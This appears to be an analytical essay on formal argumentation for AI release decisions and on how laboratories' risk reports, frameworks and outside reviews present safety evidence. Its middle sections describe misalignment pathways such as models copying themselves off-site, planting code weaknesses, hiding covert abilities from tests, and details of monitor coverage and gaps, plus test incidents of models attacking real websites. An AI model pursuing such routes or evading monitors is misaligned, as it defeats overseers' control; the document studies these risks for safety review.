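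Carneades assigns standards to statements at a particular stage of a proceeding. To represent reviewers, we can give each one their own set of standards. Suppose Ruth and Sam are considering the statement "Model X should be released". Argument A is for the statement and argument B is against it. B's premise is that the model may help attackers, which critics support by pointing out that it is good at finding flaws in code. Argument C is against that premise, but C is not defensible while argument D stands.

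Ruth and Sam both think A is stronger than B. Ruth applies the best-argument standard and approves the release. Sam requires dialectical validity and refuses, because B is still defensible. He does not rank caution above benefit, so the value-based model would misdescribe him. He would need an answer to B before approving the release. Better evidence of the benefits would not be enough, because under his standard any defensible objection blocks the release, however strong A is.

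The new test might supply one. Suppose both reviewers apply the best-argument standard to the lower-level claims and agree that E is stronger than D and that C is stronger than the evidence about finding flaws. Then C becomes defensible, B loses its premise, and Sam approves too.

Sam might instead require only a scintilla of evidence for the claim that the model may help attackers. The model's skill at finding flaws meets that standard whatever the proxy tests show, so B survives and he still refuses. He has in effect put the burden of proof on the laboratory. Ruth could ask him why so little evidence should be enough, which would be more useful than asking for a third test.

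Carneades also divides the burden of proof within a single argument. The person making the argument must always support its *ordinary premises*, but has to support its *assumptions* only once someone questions them. An *exception* counts against the argument only if the other side produces evidence for it. If the laboratory treats "the practice network resembles a real one" as an assumption, it must provide evidence when a critic questions it. Treating "the practice network is unrealistic" as an exception would instead require the critic to provide the evidence, which favours the laboratory because it usually knows far more about the network. Gordon and colleagues describe a general principle of giving this burden to whoever has better access to the evidence. Under that principle, the realism of the network would be an assumption.

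### Software and its uses

Gordon and colleagues built software, also called Carneades, that draws these graphs and calculates which statements meet their standards. Safety engineers can use an extension of GSN, one of the two common notations for safety cases, to draw challenges to an argument and mark them as defeated. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) uses this extension in reviewing safety cases with language models. Takai (2018) proposed a framework for safety cases with explicit counter-arguments and showed that Dung's preferred extensions can be defined for it. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses a logic program to check whether a case's top claim follows from its arguments, evidence and assumptions.

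Some engineers don't want software to decide contested claims. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a tool, Clarissa/asce, that marks which parts of a safety case are still open to question. If an investigation confirms a doubt, the engineers must normally change the argument or the system.

This suits engineers who can keep working until nobody has a serious objection, but it works less well for reviewers who will still disagree on the day of the decision. Clarissa/asce would show that D was unanswered. It would not show that one reviewer was willing to release the model anyway, because it has no equivalent of Bench-Capon's audiences.

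There seem to be no published examples of an AI laboratory using audiences or proof standards to explain a release. The closest work concerns research papers about AI. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) presents Lara, a language in which researchers write their claims so that software can check how they relate. In one example, two claims disagree about which of two methods makes a language model more accurate in the same experimental setting, and Lara reports an unresolved conflict. In another, the claims concern different settings, so Lara does not treat them as conflicting.

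Reviewers of safety tests could use the same check. "The model can break into the network" and "The model cannot break into the network" may both be true if one laboratory allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and the other allowed 10 million. Software could find these apparent contradictions if each claim included the test conditions from its evaluation record.

Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, recommend argumentation for systems that show a decision-maker the evidence for and against several hypotheses rather than giving her one recommendation. A reviewer with her own acceptance threshold needs something close to this. The paper is a position paper, so it gives reasons to try the approach but doesn't test whether people decide better with it.

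### Whether the graphs help

The evidence that formal arguments help is thin even in established industries. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon surveyed 20 papers that proposed making safety, security or similar arguments more formal. Few explicitly claimed a benefit, and none provided substantial evidence of one. Graydon also warned that formal logic limits the audience to people who can read it. The graph for Model X avoids most of that problem because its arguments are in plain English and only the rules for combining them are formal, but nobody has shown that it would help reviewers.

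Safety arguments are hard to review by hand, and Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) complained in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* that manual reviews need expensive expertise. Software that found the disputed steps would save some of that effort, provided that people had drawn the argument graph correctly.

Two people could easily draw different graphs of the same dispute, and the available studies provide little evidence of how often they would. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026), two annotators rated graphs that a language model had drawn from written texts. On a scale from 1 to 3, the graphs averaged 2.96 for completeness and 2.92 for faithfulness to the text. The annotators gave identical scores 97% of the time for completeness and 88% of the time for faithfulness.

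Those rates are less impressive than they look, because nearly every score was a 3. Two annotators who chose scores of 2 and 3 at random, with the same averages, would agree about 92% of the time on completeness and 85% on faithfulness. The study also asked people to judge finished graphs. A better test for this purpose would give several reviewers the same safety report, have each draw the attacks independently, and count the attacks they had in common.

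### Choosing the attacks

Bench-Capon assumes that the people in a dispute agree on which arguments to consider and which ones attack which, but reviewers of an AI model often won't. The proxy tests measured whether Model X could break into a network alone, so a reviewer who worries that it would speed up skilled attackers might deny that C attacks B. In her graph, B stands whatever happens to C, so the new test doesn't affect B.

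The labels matter as much as the attacks. Whether elicitation was "weak" depends partly on how much effort someone thinks a test deserves, so the laboratory could argue that D should be labelled as promoting caution, not as a fact. Fact outranks caution, so D's attack on C would then fail for every audience. C would defeat B, and the two reviewers, who would otherwise disagree, would both accept A before anyone had run the new test.

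Some arguments promote more than one value. A security company might argue that Model X should be released because it would help defenders, and this argument promotes both benefit and caution. *Preference based argumentation* extends Bench-Capon's theory to such cases, but someone then has to decide how to compare combinations of values.

Despite these problems, the graphs are still useful because a reviewer who rejects an arrow or a label can point to it. But the problems mean the laboratory shouldn't be the only one drawing the graphs. If two reviewers submit separate graphs, software can compare them and list the attacks that appear in only one.

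### Degrees of strength

In the basic theory, an attack either succeeds completely or fails completely. Once the laboratory adds E, D has no effect, although most reviewers would remain a little worried about elicitation. The theory therefore exaggerates how much one new test can reduce disagreement. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) supports adding both probabilities and links between arguments that support one another.

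In one probabilistic version, a reviewer gives each attack a probability of being sound. Suppose the reviewer who puts caution first thinks there is a 70% chance that weak elicitation undermines the proxy tests, and a 90% chance that failing those tests, if they were sound, would answer the worry about attackers. Before the new test, she should accept A only if D's attack is unsound and C's is sound. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%.

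Now suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the new test answers D. The chance that D still undermines C is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%, so the probability that she should accept A rises to 0.86 × 0.9, or about 77%. Under the basic theory she would simply accept A, but with a 23% chance that the worry about attackers still stands, she might reasonably refuse.

Other versions give each argument a strength between 0 and 1. In a simple version, an argument's final strength is its starting score multiplied by one minus the final strength of its attacker. With starting scores of 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.9 for C and 0.6 for D, A ends up at 0.44. Adding E with a score of 0.8 raises A to 0.75. Researchers have used scores of this general kind to detect fake news and online shopping fraud, according to works cited in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025).

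Fraud detectors can be checked against known fraud cases, but nobody has a set of past AI releases to show whether 0.75 is high enough. The scores are also harder to interpret than probabilities, because a different formula would give different strengths from the same starting points. Reviewers who can defend probabilities should use them, while others can at least avoid false precision by using the basic graph.

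### Graphs too large to read

A real safety case might need hundreds of arguments, and few people would read a graph of that size. One group in Graydon's survey generated safety arguments automatically from mathematical proofs, but acknowledged that converting the proofs directly gave far too much detail. Another group proposed diagrams in which readers could collapse or expand parts of an argument on screen.

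When reviewers disagree, software could also hide any argument that every audience accepts or every audience rejects. Before the new test, this would have left only A and the attack from B that the two reviewers judged differently.

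## What laboratories publish and where the verdict enters

A reviewer can graph a laboratory's reasoning only if she can find the separate arguments in what it publishes. Most companies first write a safety framework, a policy on which abilities will trigger which safeguards. They then apply it to each new model in a system card. Anthropic also assesses its models and safeguards together in risk reports. A company can build its tolerance for risk into a threshold, a label such as "Critical", or a rating such as "low" without stating that tolerance.

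### The arithmetic behind Anthropic's rating

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It covers the models the company had by 15 July, including Model 2, which only its own staff use. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic considers whether a model with access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them in a way that makes serious harm more likely later, for instance by altering the results of safety research. It lists eight ways this could happen, including a model copying itself to outside computers or hiding weaknesses in code for a future model to exploit.

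*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, explains the arithmetic. Anthropic wants to know how much catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned models after its safeguards have done what they can. It argues that little of the risk comes from pathways missing from its list (Claim 7) or from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose (Claim 8). It then divides the rest into three types and breaks each into three factors:

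risk = probability that the misalignment exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No level given | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, combined with harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

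Known misalignment is misbehaviour that Anthropic has reason to expect, usually because it has already seen some. Pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs. Context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions so narrow that testers might never create them.

The formula multiplies verbal ratings, so its result depends on how readers interpret them. For pervasive misalignment, a reader who takes "very low" to mean 1% and "somewhat low" to mean 20% would get 0.2%. A reader who takes them to mean 10% and 40% would get 4%, twenty times as much. Both readings are consistent with Anthropic's wording. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the levels have no strict definition, so the overall rating is partly a matter of impression. The IPCC, by contrast, tells its authors that "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%.

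Readers also can't tell from these words how Anthropic combined its arguments. Anthropic concludes from four sub-claims that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It judges misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and, separately, on its alignment assessment. It judges misalignment only "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with deliberately misaligned models and, separately, on a review of how it trained the new ones. Four arguments can support a stronger conclusion than any one of them. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and each "unlikely" argument alone would lower the probability to 20% and each "somewhat unlikely" argument to 35%. If the four arguments were independent, together they would lower it to about 1.8%. If they all depended on the same assumption, they might lower it no further than 20%.

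Several entries in the table share an assumption that is not listed there, Claim 1, which is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight on purpose. These entries depend on Claim 1 because Anthropic treats not having seen severe misalignment as evidence that there is none. If models could hide severe misalignment, not seeing it would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and would therefore be little evidence either way.

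Anthropic supports Claim 1 with tests in which its models do badly at hidden reasoning and at disguising their actions. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that a model with strong covert abilities might recognise those tests and hide its abilities there too. Reviewer 4 has the same worry about the break-in test.

Claim 5 is easier to check from outside. Anthropic expects that a model would need several attempts to cause catastrophic harm, that many of them would happen where the company is watching, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. The chance of catching at least one depends heavily on the number of attempts. If monitoring had an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, it would catch at least one of 20 attempts 88% of the time, but at least one of 3 only 27% of the time.

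Anthropic publishes some of the figures readers need to make their own estimates. One monitor checks a quarter of the exchanges in which a common coding agent might do something with real consequences. A second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Staff then read about 50 transcripts a week. Readers who doubt that harm is "likely to be mitigated" can cite these findings whatever level of risk they accept.

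This section of the report presents findings and interpretations, and its numbered claims show which finding supports which interpretation. It gives the risk estimate only as a word. Anthropic discusses the benefits of its work in a later section, which keeps the weighing of risks against benefits separate from the ratings. The chief executive and the designated officer remain responsible for the verdict.

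### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August after incidents during cybersecurity tests. According to Mowshowitz, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and attacked real websites in three of them, and Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old runs after a similar incident at OpenAI.

Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", and that it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Choosing a higher rating for that reason is reasonable. Suppose the company thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if its arguments are right and 5% if they are wrong. If there is a 1% chance that they are wrong, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 0.15%. If there is a 10% chance, it is about 0.6%, although the arguments have not changed. But the word "low" covers both the size of the risk and Anthropic's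 confidence in its estimate. A medical panel using GRADE would report the two separately. A reader can't tell whether stronger arguments or fewer incidents would bring the rating down again.

Mowshowitz also objects that the claims could never have supported "very low" overall, because Claim 8 already puts the risk from engineered misalignment at "low" and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic could reply that it rated only misalignment that arises naturally, since it uses Claim 8 to justify leaving out the engineered kind. Mowshowitz leans towards "medium". Without definitions of these ratings, nobody can tell how much of his disagreement with Anthropic is about the danger rather than the meaning of the words.

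Earlier documents show that one level can cover different amounts of risk. Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible" in its February *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, and "very low, but higher than for previous models" in its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Readers learned of increases in April and August, but only the August increase changed the level.

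Anthropic changed a rating for chemical and biological weapons for a different reason. It uses classifiers, programs that block dangerous exchanges, to stop its models from helping people make such weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and when it did, it retroactively raised its February rating for weapons of known types from "very low" to "low".

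The February rating was wrong because the record it was based on was wrong, so the error affected both cautious and relaxed readers. If a risk report listed what each safeguard covered and how staff had checked the coverage, readers could see which ratings to revise when someone found a gap.

Anthropic assesses automated research with CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's researchers once had to solve. Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%, an estimate that readers can dispute even if they accept Model 2's score.

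The relevant capability threshold is reached when AI's own contribution doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic judged that its models had not reached it, but with less confidence than before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold.

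### Stated limitations and review

Anthropic lists four limitations of its argument about misalignment. Its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, or they might change suddenly as they grow larger. They might recognise tests more often than it thinks. They might also have context-dependent misalignment that is harder to find and more harmful than it expects. In safety-case terms, these are defeaters that Anthropic has left open. It acknowledges that if Claim 1 is false, many of the other claims also fail. The list would be more useful if Anthropic added, for each doubt, the rating it would give if that doubt were justified.

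The risk report also includes a review of the misalignment argument, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Claude raised at least one concern that Mowshowitz shares, about whether training had influenced the tests Anthropic relies on. Such criticism can be useful whoever makes it, because people can check it. A review that found nothing wrong would not have reassured anyone who doubts Claim 1, because a model with covert abilities could also write a misleading review.

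Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, may ask for an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for this one. METR reviewed two sections under separate arrangements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

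### OpenAI's "Critical" label

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by ability. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI set out before it released GPT-6 Astra. The first is that the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

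In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. In September it said that Astra had reached that level. Both statements are interpretations, but they set different standards of proof. A company can say it "cannot rule out" a capability when the evidence fails to show that the model is safe, so a few worrying results can be enough. Saying that a model has reached a level requires positive evidence of the capability. Readers who know which standard OpenAI used can tell roughly how strong its evidence was.

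In the first point of its launch summary, OpenAI states that Astra meets the threshold and then that it has "accordingly" strengthened its protections. It moves from an interpretation to a response without saying how much risk remained. OpenAI had earlier promised to be open about the remaining risks, and a list of them helps. But a reviewer with a 1% threshold needs to know whether the company thinks the remaining chance of a major attack is nearer to 0.1% or 5%.

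OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated list of changes in the system card for Astra. Nineteen days after the release, it noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Anthropic keeps a similar list. Three days after publishing its April risk update, it corrected the text to say that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system rather than the whole system. That correction could change a reader's estimate, and the list lets her find it without comparing two versions line by line.

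### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework uses "Critical Capability Levels". The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* applies the framework to a model from November 2025 and defines these as levels at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". The company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each level at the smallest set of abilities that would be enough to do so. It also sets alert thresholds, which give an earlier warning.

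According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google stated that the model had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level. The claim that it reached the alert threshold is close to a finding, because a test score can settle it. The claim that it did not reach the critical level is an interpretation, and the reader needs to know why scores high enough for an alert did not show the critical ability. Neither claim is a risk estimate, and the word "heightened" does not specify the baseline or the size of the increase.

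Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* now has a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, the two abilities in DeepMind's scheming safety case. It also has critical levels for automated machine-learning research.

Meta's model card for Llama 4, from April 2025, gives readers much less. Meta tested whether the model could automate cyberattacks, exploit security flaws and automate harmful workflows. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Meta's account of its methods covers threat modelling exercises and challenges built around the abilities those exercises identified. Meta concluded that the model did not add a risk that could plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack. The card gives no scores for these tests, so a reader who disagrees with that conclusion cannot recalculate it. The record and the finding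 are missing, and Meta's one-sentence conclusion combines the interpretation, the risk estimate and something close to a verdict.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has nearly the opposite structure. xAI measures the model's behaviour under two headings, malicious use and loss of control. It assesses dangerous abilities separately, for weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. This helps readers, because a low rate of harmful answers could come from refusals or from lack of skill, and an attacker may get round refusals. For each risk, xAI undertakes to describe its method and results, which are the first two steps. It sets aside no comparable place for an estimate of the remaining risk or for its reasons for releasing the model.

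Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines eight documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to see how test evidence becomes a public claim of safety. Samadi argues that the companies present these documents as neutral, while the evidence that mattered most to the decision may stay inside the company. A close reading of so few documents can't show how much evidence the companies hold back, but the argument fits the examples above, in which the most information is missing near the verdict.

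The companies also write their conclusions as "we", so readers have to look elsewhere to learn who made the decision. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. If the two disagreed about a model, readers couldn't tell from a conclusion written as "we".

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice and giving its safety framework to the EU's AI Office (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The Code also requires a report on each model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which must cover how they manage risks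 from models they use only internally. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Evidence required | Conclusion required | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Documentation of tests and risk analysis, with samples of inputs and outputs | Why the remaining risk is acceptable | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| SB 53 | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk, and their results | No statement that the risk is acceptable | The public; a state emergency office also receives summaries on internal use |
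| RAISE Act | Broadly as in SB 53 | Broadly as in SB 53 | The public and a new state office |

The Code comes closest to the separation described here. Under it, a company is asked to put the documentation and the justification in different parts of the model report, and to state what would make the justification fail. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft written as if by an imaginary developer, also has separate headings for the contents of model reports, their updates and the work of outside assessors. An official in the AI Office could reject a company's verdict and still use its evidence, but most reviewers will never see the full reports, and the public summary might give them only the verdict.

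SB 53 gives the public more but leaves open what counts as a result. A company could report "0 of 60 attempts succeeded" or "we assessed the risk as low", and both would be results of an assessment in ordinary English. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This may give companies a reason to write "low" instead of "below 1%", because "low" is much harder to prove false. A vague framework is also harder to violate, and Stelling and colleagues write that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as one.

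The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This would have made release depend on a safety verdict, but the bill did not define how much risk was unreasonable. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's.

### How outsiders have graded the companies

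Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave each company a score, with quotations and reasons, on every criterion. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

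| Area | Median score | Score from matching the best company on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The last row includes the acceptance threshold. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company that states no risk tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't examine it or notice when the company relaxes it. Some companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

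The scores depend on SaferAI's own idea of good risk management, because Stelling and colleagues based their criteria on an approach that one of them, Siméon Campos, had proposed with others earlier that year. The scores measure whether a company wrote a commitment down, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. Companies, including Anthropic, have since revised their frameworks. The finding about risk tolerance is less open to these doubts than the overall scores, because anyone can check a framework and see that the number is missing.

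Other gradings cover more than safety. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators in December 2025. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers changed both the indicators and the companies, so the fall does not measure any one company's change in openness. A company could also score well by disclosing its training data and computing power while saying little about how it judged a model safe.

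The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's comparison graded how much detail companies reported on dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic's reporting on chemical and biological tests of Claude Opus 4 was rated highly detailed, with more than ten evaluations and baselines from both humans and other models. Google DeepMind's reporting for Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated moderately detailed, and DeepSeek reported no such tests for R1. These grades measure the amount of evidence, so, as with STREAM, two readers could agree on them and still disagree about how safe each model is.

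### Why companies hold detail back

Anthropic removed text from its *Pilot Risk Report* (2025) that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". It showed the full version to METR and to an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic redacted one appendix so completely that the contents list omits its title.

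The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold a working attack or the details of a virology question, but a much weaker reason to withhold how many questions there were or how many the model answered. Withholding text for commercial reasons also involves a value judgement, because someone has to weigh what the public would gain from the text against what the company would lose. The company has an interest in how that is decided, so it matters that somebody else saw the full version.

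The third reason is the resources required, mainly time. Before its staff began to use Model 2 widely, Anthropic held a review that, for practical reasons, was much shorter than a full risk assessment. Mowshowitz notes that the evidence at that stage comes mostly or entirely from earlier versions of a model. A 186-page argument takes months to write and check. Test logs take far less time because the testing software can write them automatically, so a company short of time could still publish the evidence first and its interpretation later.

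None of these reasons explains why the rating levels have no definitions. Anthropic could define "low" as, for example, a chance of catastrophe below 1% over the next year without helping anyone build a weapon or revealing a trade secret. If a single number seemed too precise, it could give a range. Readers could then object if they thought the threshold was too high.

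## What outside reviews of laboratory risk reports have shown

Anthropic has repeatedly shown METR material that it keeps from the public. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published at least five reviews of the company's risk reports or parts of them. In two of these, METR agreed with Anthropic's risk rating but disputed something else important, so the ratings alone would not have shown the disagreement.

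### How METR rates a claim

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, explains that METR picks out the claims the company's argument depends on and asks three questions about each.

| Dimension | What METR asks |
|---|---|
| Adequacy of information | Did the company explain its evidence clearly, or could it easily clear up ambiguities by sharing more? |
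| Analytical rigour | Does the reasoning support the claim, and is the company realistic about how strong the evidence is? |
| Agreement | Does evidence from the report or anywhere else strongly support the claim? |

The first question is mostly about the record and the findings, and the second about the steps from there to an interpretation and a risk estimate. METR answers the third with its own view, using whatever it knows. It doesn't rate whether the risk is worth taking, so readers who accept different levels of risk can all use the ratings.

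METR also grades each issue it finds. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue adds meaningful uncertainty about a claim but doesn't change the main conclusion, while a critical issue would probably change it.

### The survey of 16 staff

The May review covers Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic reasoned that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other sciences, so it concluded that the risk was very low in those fields too.

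Opus 4.6 and its predecessors had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests were no longer very informative. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

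METR considered this a significant issue, because someone who chose that answer could have meant any probability from 0% to 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40%, a serious possibility, would have produced the same survey results as sixteen who thought it was 1 in 1,000. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

Anthropic contacted the five of the 16 respondents who first gave a higher answer, and said afterwards that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not go back to the other eleven in the same way, so any of them who had misread the question in the opposite direction would still have been counted as "unlikely". METR also thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey,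 but rated this a minor issue because nothing in Anthropic's account of the follow-ups suggested strong pressure. However, METR saw only summaries of the follow-ups.

Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR listed this as a significant issue in its original review because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". An accurate finding would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, four of them after a follow-up, and one did not answer directly.

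Even if all 15 people sincerely answered "unlikely" and were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, up to about 18% of their colleagues could have held the opposite view, by the same calculation that gives an upper bound for zero successes in a test. METR rated the small sample only a minor issue and was more worried about whether staff can judge these things at all. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it sceptical of people's estimates of AI's effect on their own work.

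The survey's wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. Staff read at the start that their answers would be one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR suggested more neutral wording.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR had two objections to the reasoning that a better survey would not have answered. Anthropic had given no explicit argument that AI research is a good early indicator for other sciences. METR thought it probably is, but wanted evidence, such as comparisons between models and human experts in several fields. Anthropic had also looked only at full automation. If AI ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the research directions, progress could still speed up enormously. METR's updated review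 gives these ratings:

| Anthropic's claim | Information | Rigour | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Not rated | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agree |
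| It would still be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Not rated | Sufficient | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident, it will need a fuller report | Not rated | Sufficient | Agree |

The second and third rows are compatible, despite appearances, because METR based its view of the third claim on different evidence. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous science. Anthropic had also privately sent METR examples of the model's mistakes and data on its use inside the company. These helped, but METR still needed the outside evidence to call the risk very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original risk report.

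Months of public use are good evidence about what Opus 4.6 could do, because many capable people had reason to try. Nobody had that evidence when Anthropic released the model in February, so it supports the risk estimate without showing that Anthropic had good enough grounds for that estimate at the time. With a more dangerous model, the harm might occur during those months of public use.

The outside evidence also affected METR's severity grades, including those for flaws in the survey. METR wrote that without this evidence it would have asked for much more information and, if the answers had been too weak, would have called some of the issues critical. Because METR states what it relied on, a reader who gives less weight to the months of public use can see that she should move some "significant" issues up to "critical".

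METR published two versions of the review. One covered the risk report as it stood on 27 April, and the other allowed for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, including one about the missing answer. The rating for information is "sufficient" only in the second version. METR recommended that readers use the first version, which includes both the mistake and the criticism.

### A doubling of the pace of progress

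By August, Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the new threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs. This covers the case METR had raised in May, in which AI greatly speeds up research without taking it over completely.

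METR studied the question from August to October with far more access than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the differing public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. A series of readings of the same threshold followed over the next three months.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| August, public report | Anthropic | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
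| August, private report | Anthropic | The central estimate is just below 2, but it is "plausible we do exceed this factor" |
| Early November, filing for a share sale | Anthropic | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | The models of 15 July had plausibly crossed it |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic has already crossed it |
| 10 November, amended filing | Anthropic | The company has met it, judging by the progress it expects |

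The public and private versions of the August report differ mainly in how uncertain Anthropic sounds. A reader of the public version would conclude that Anthropic had ruled out a doubling, while a reader of the private version would conclude that there was close to a 50% chance of one, though Anthropic added that its estimate was more likely too high than too low. According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". This criticism is fair, because admitting that the figure might be above 2 would not have taught a rival anything about how to train models.

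METR's own estimate is less precise than 1.97 suggests. The main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress and so made the recent rise look too steep.

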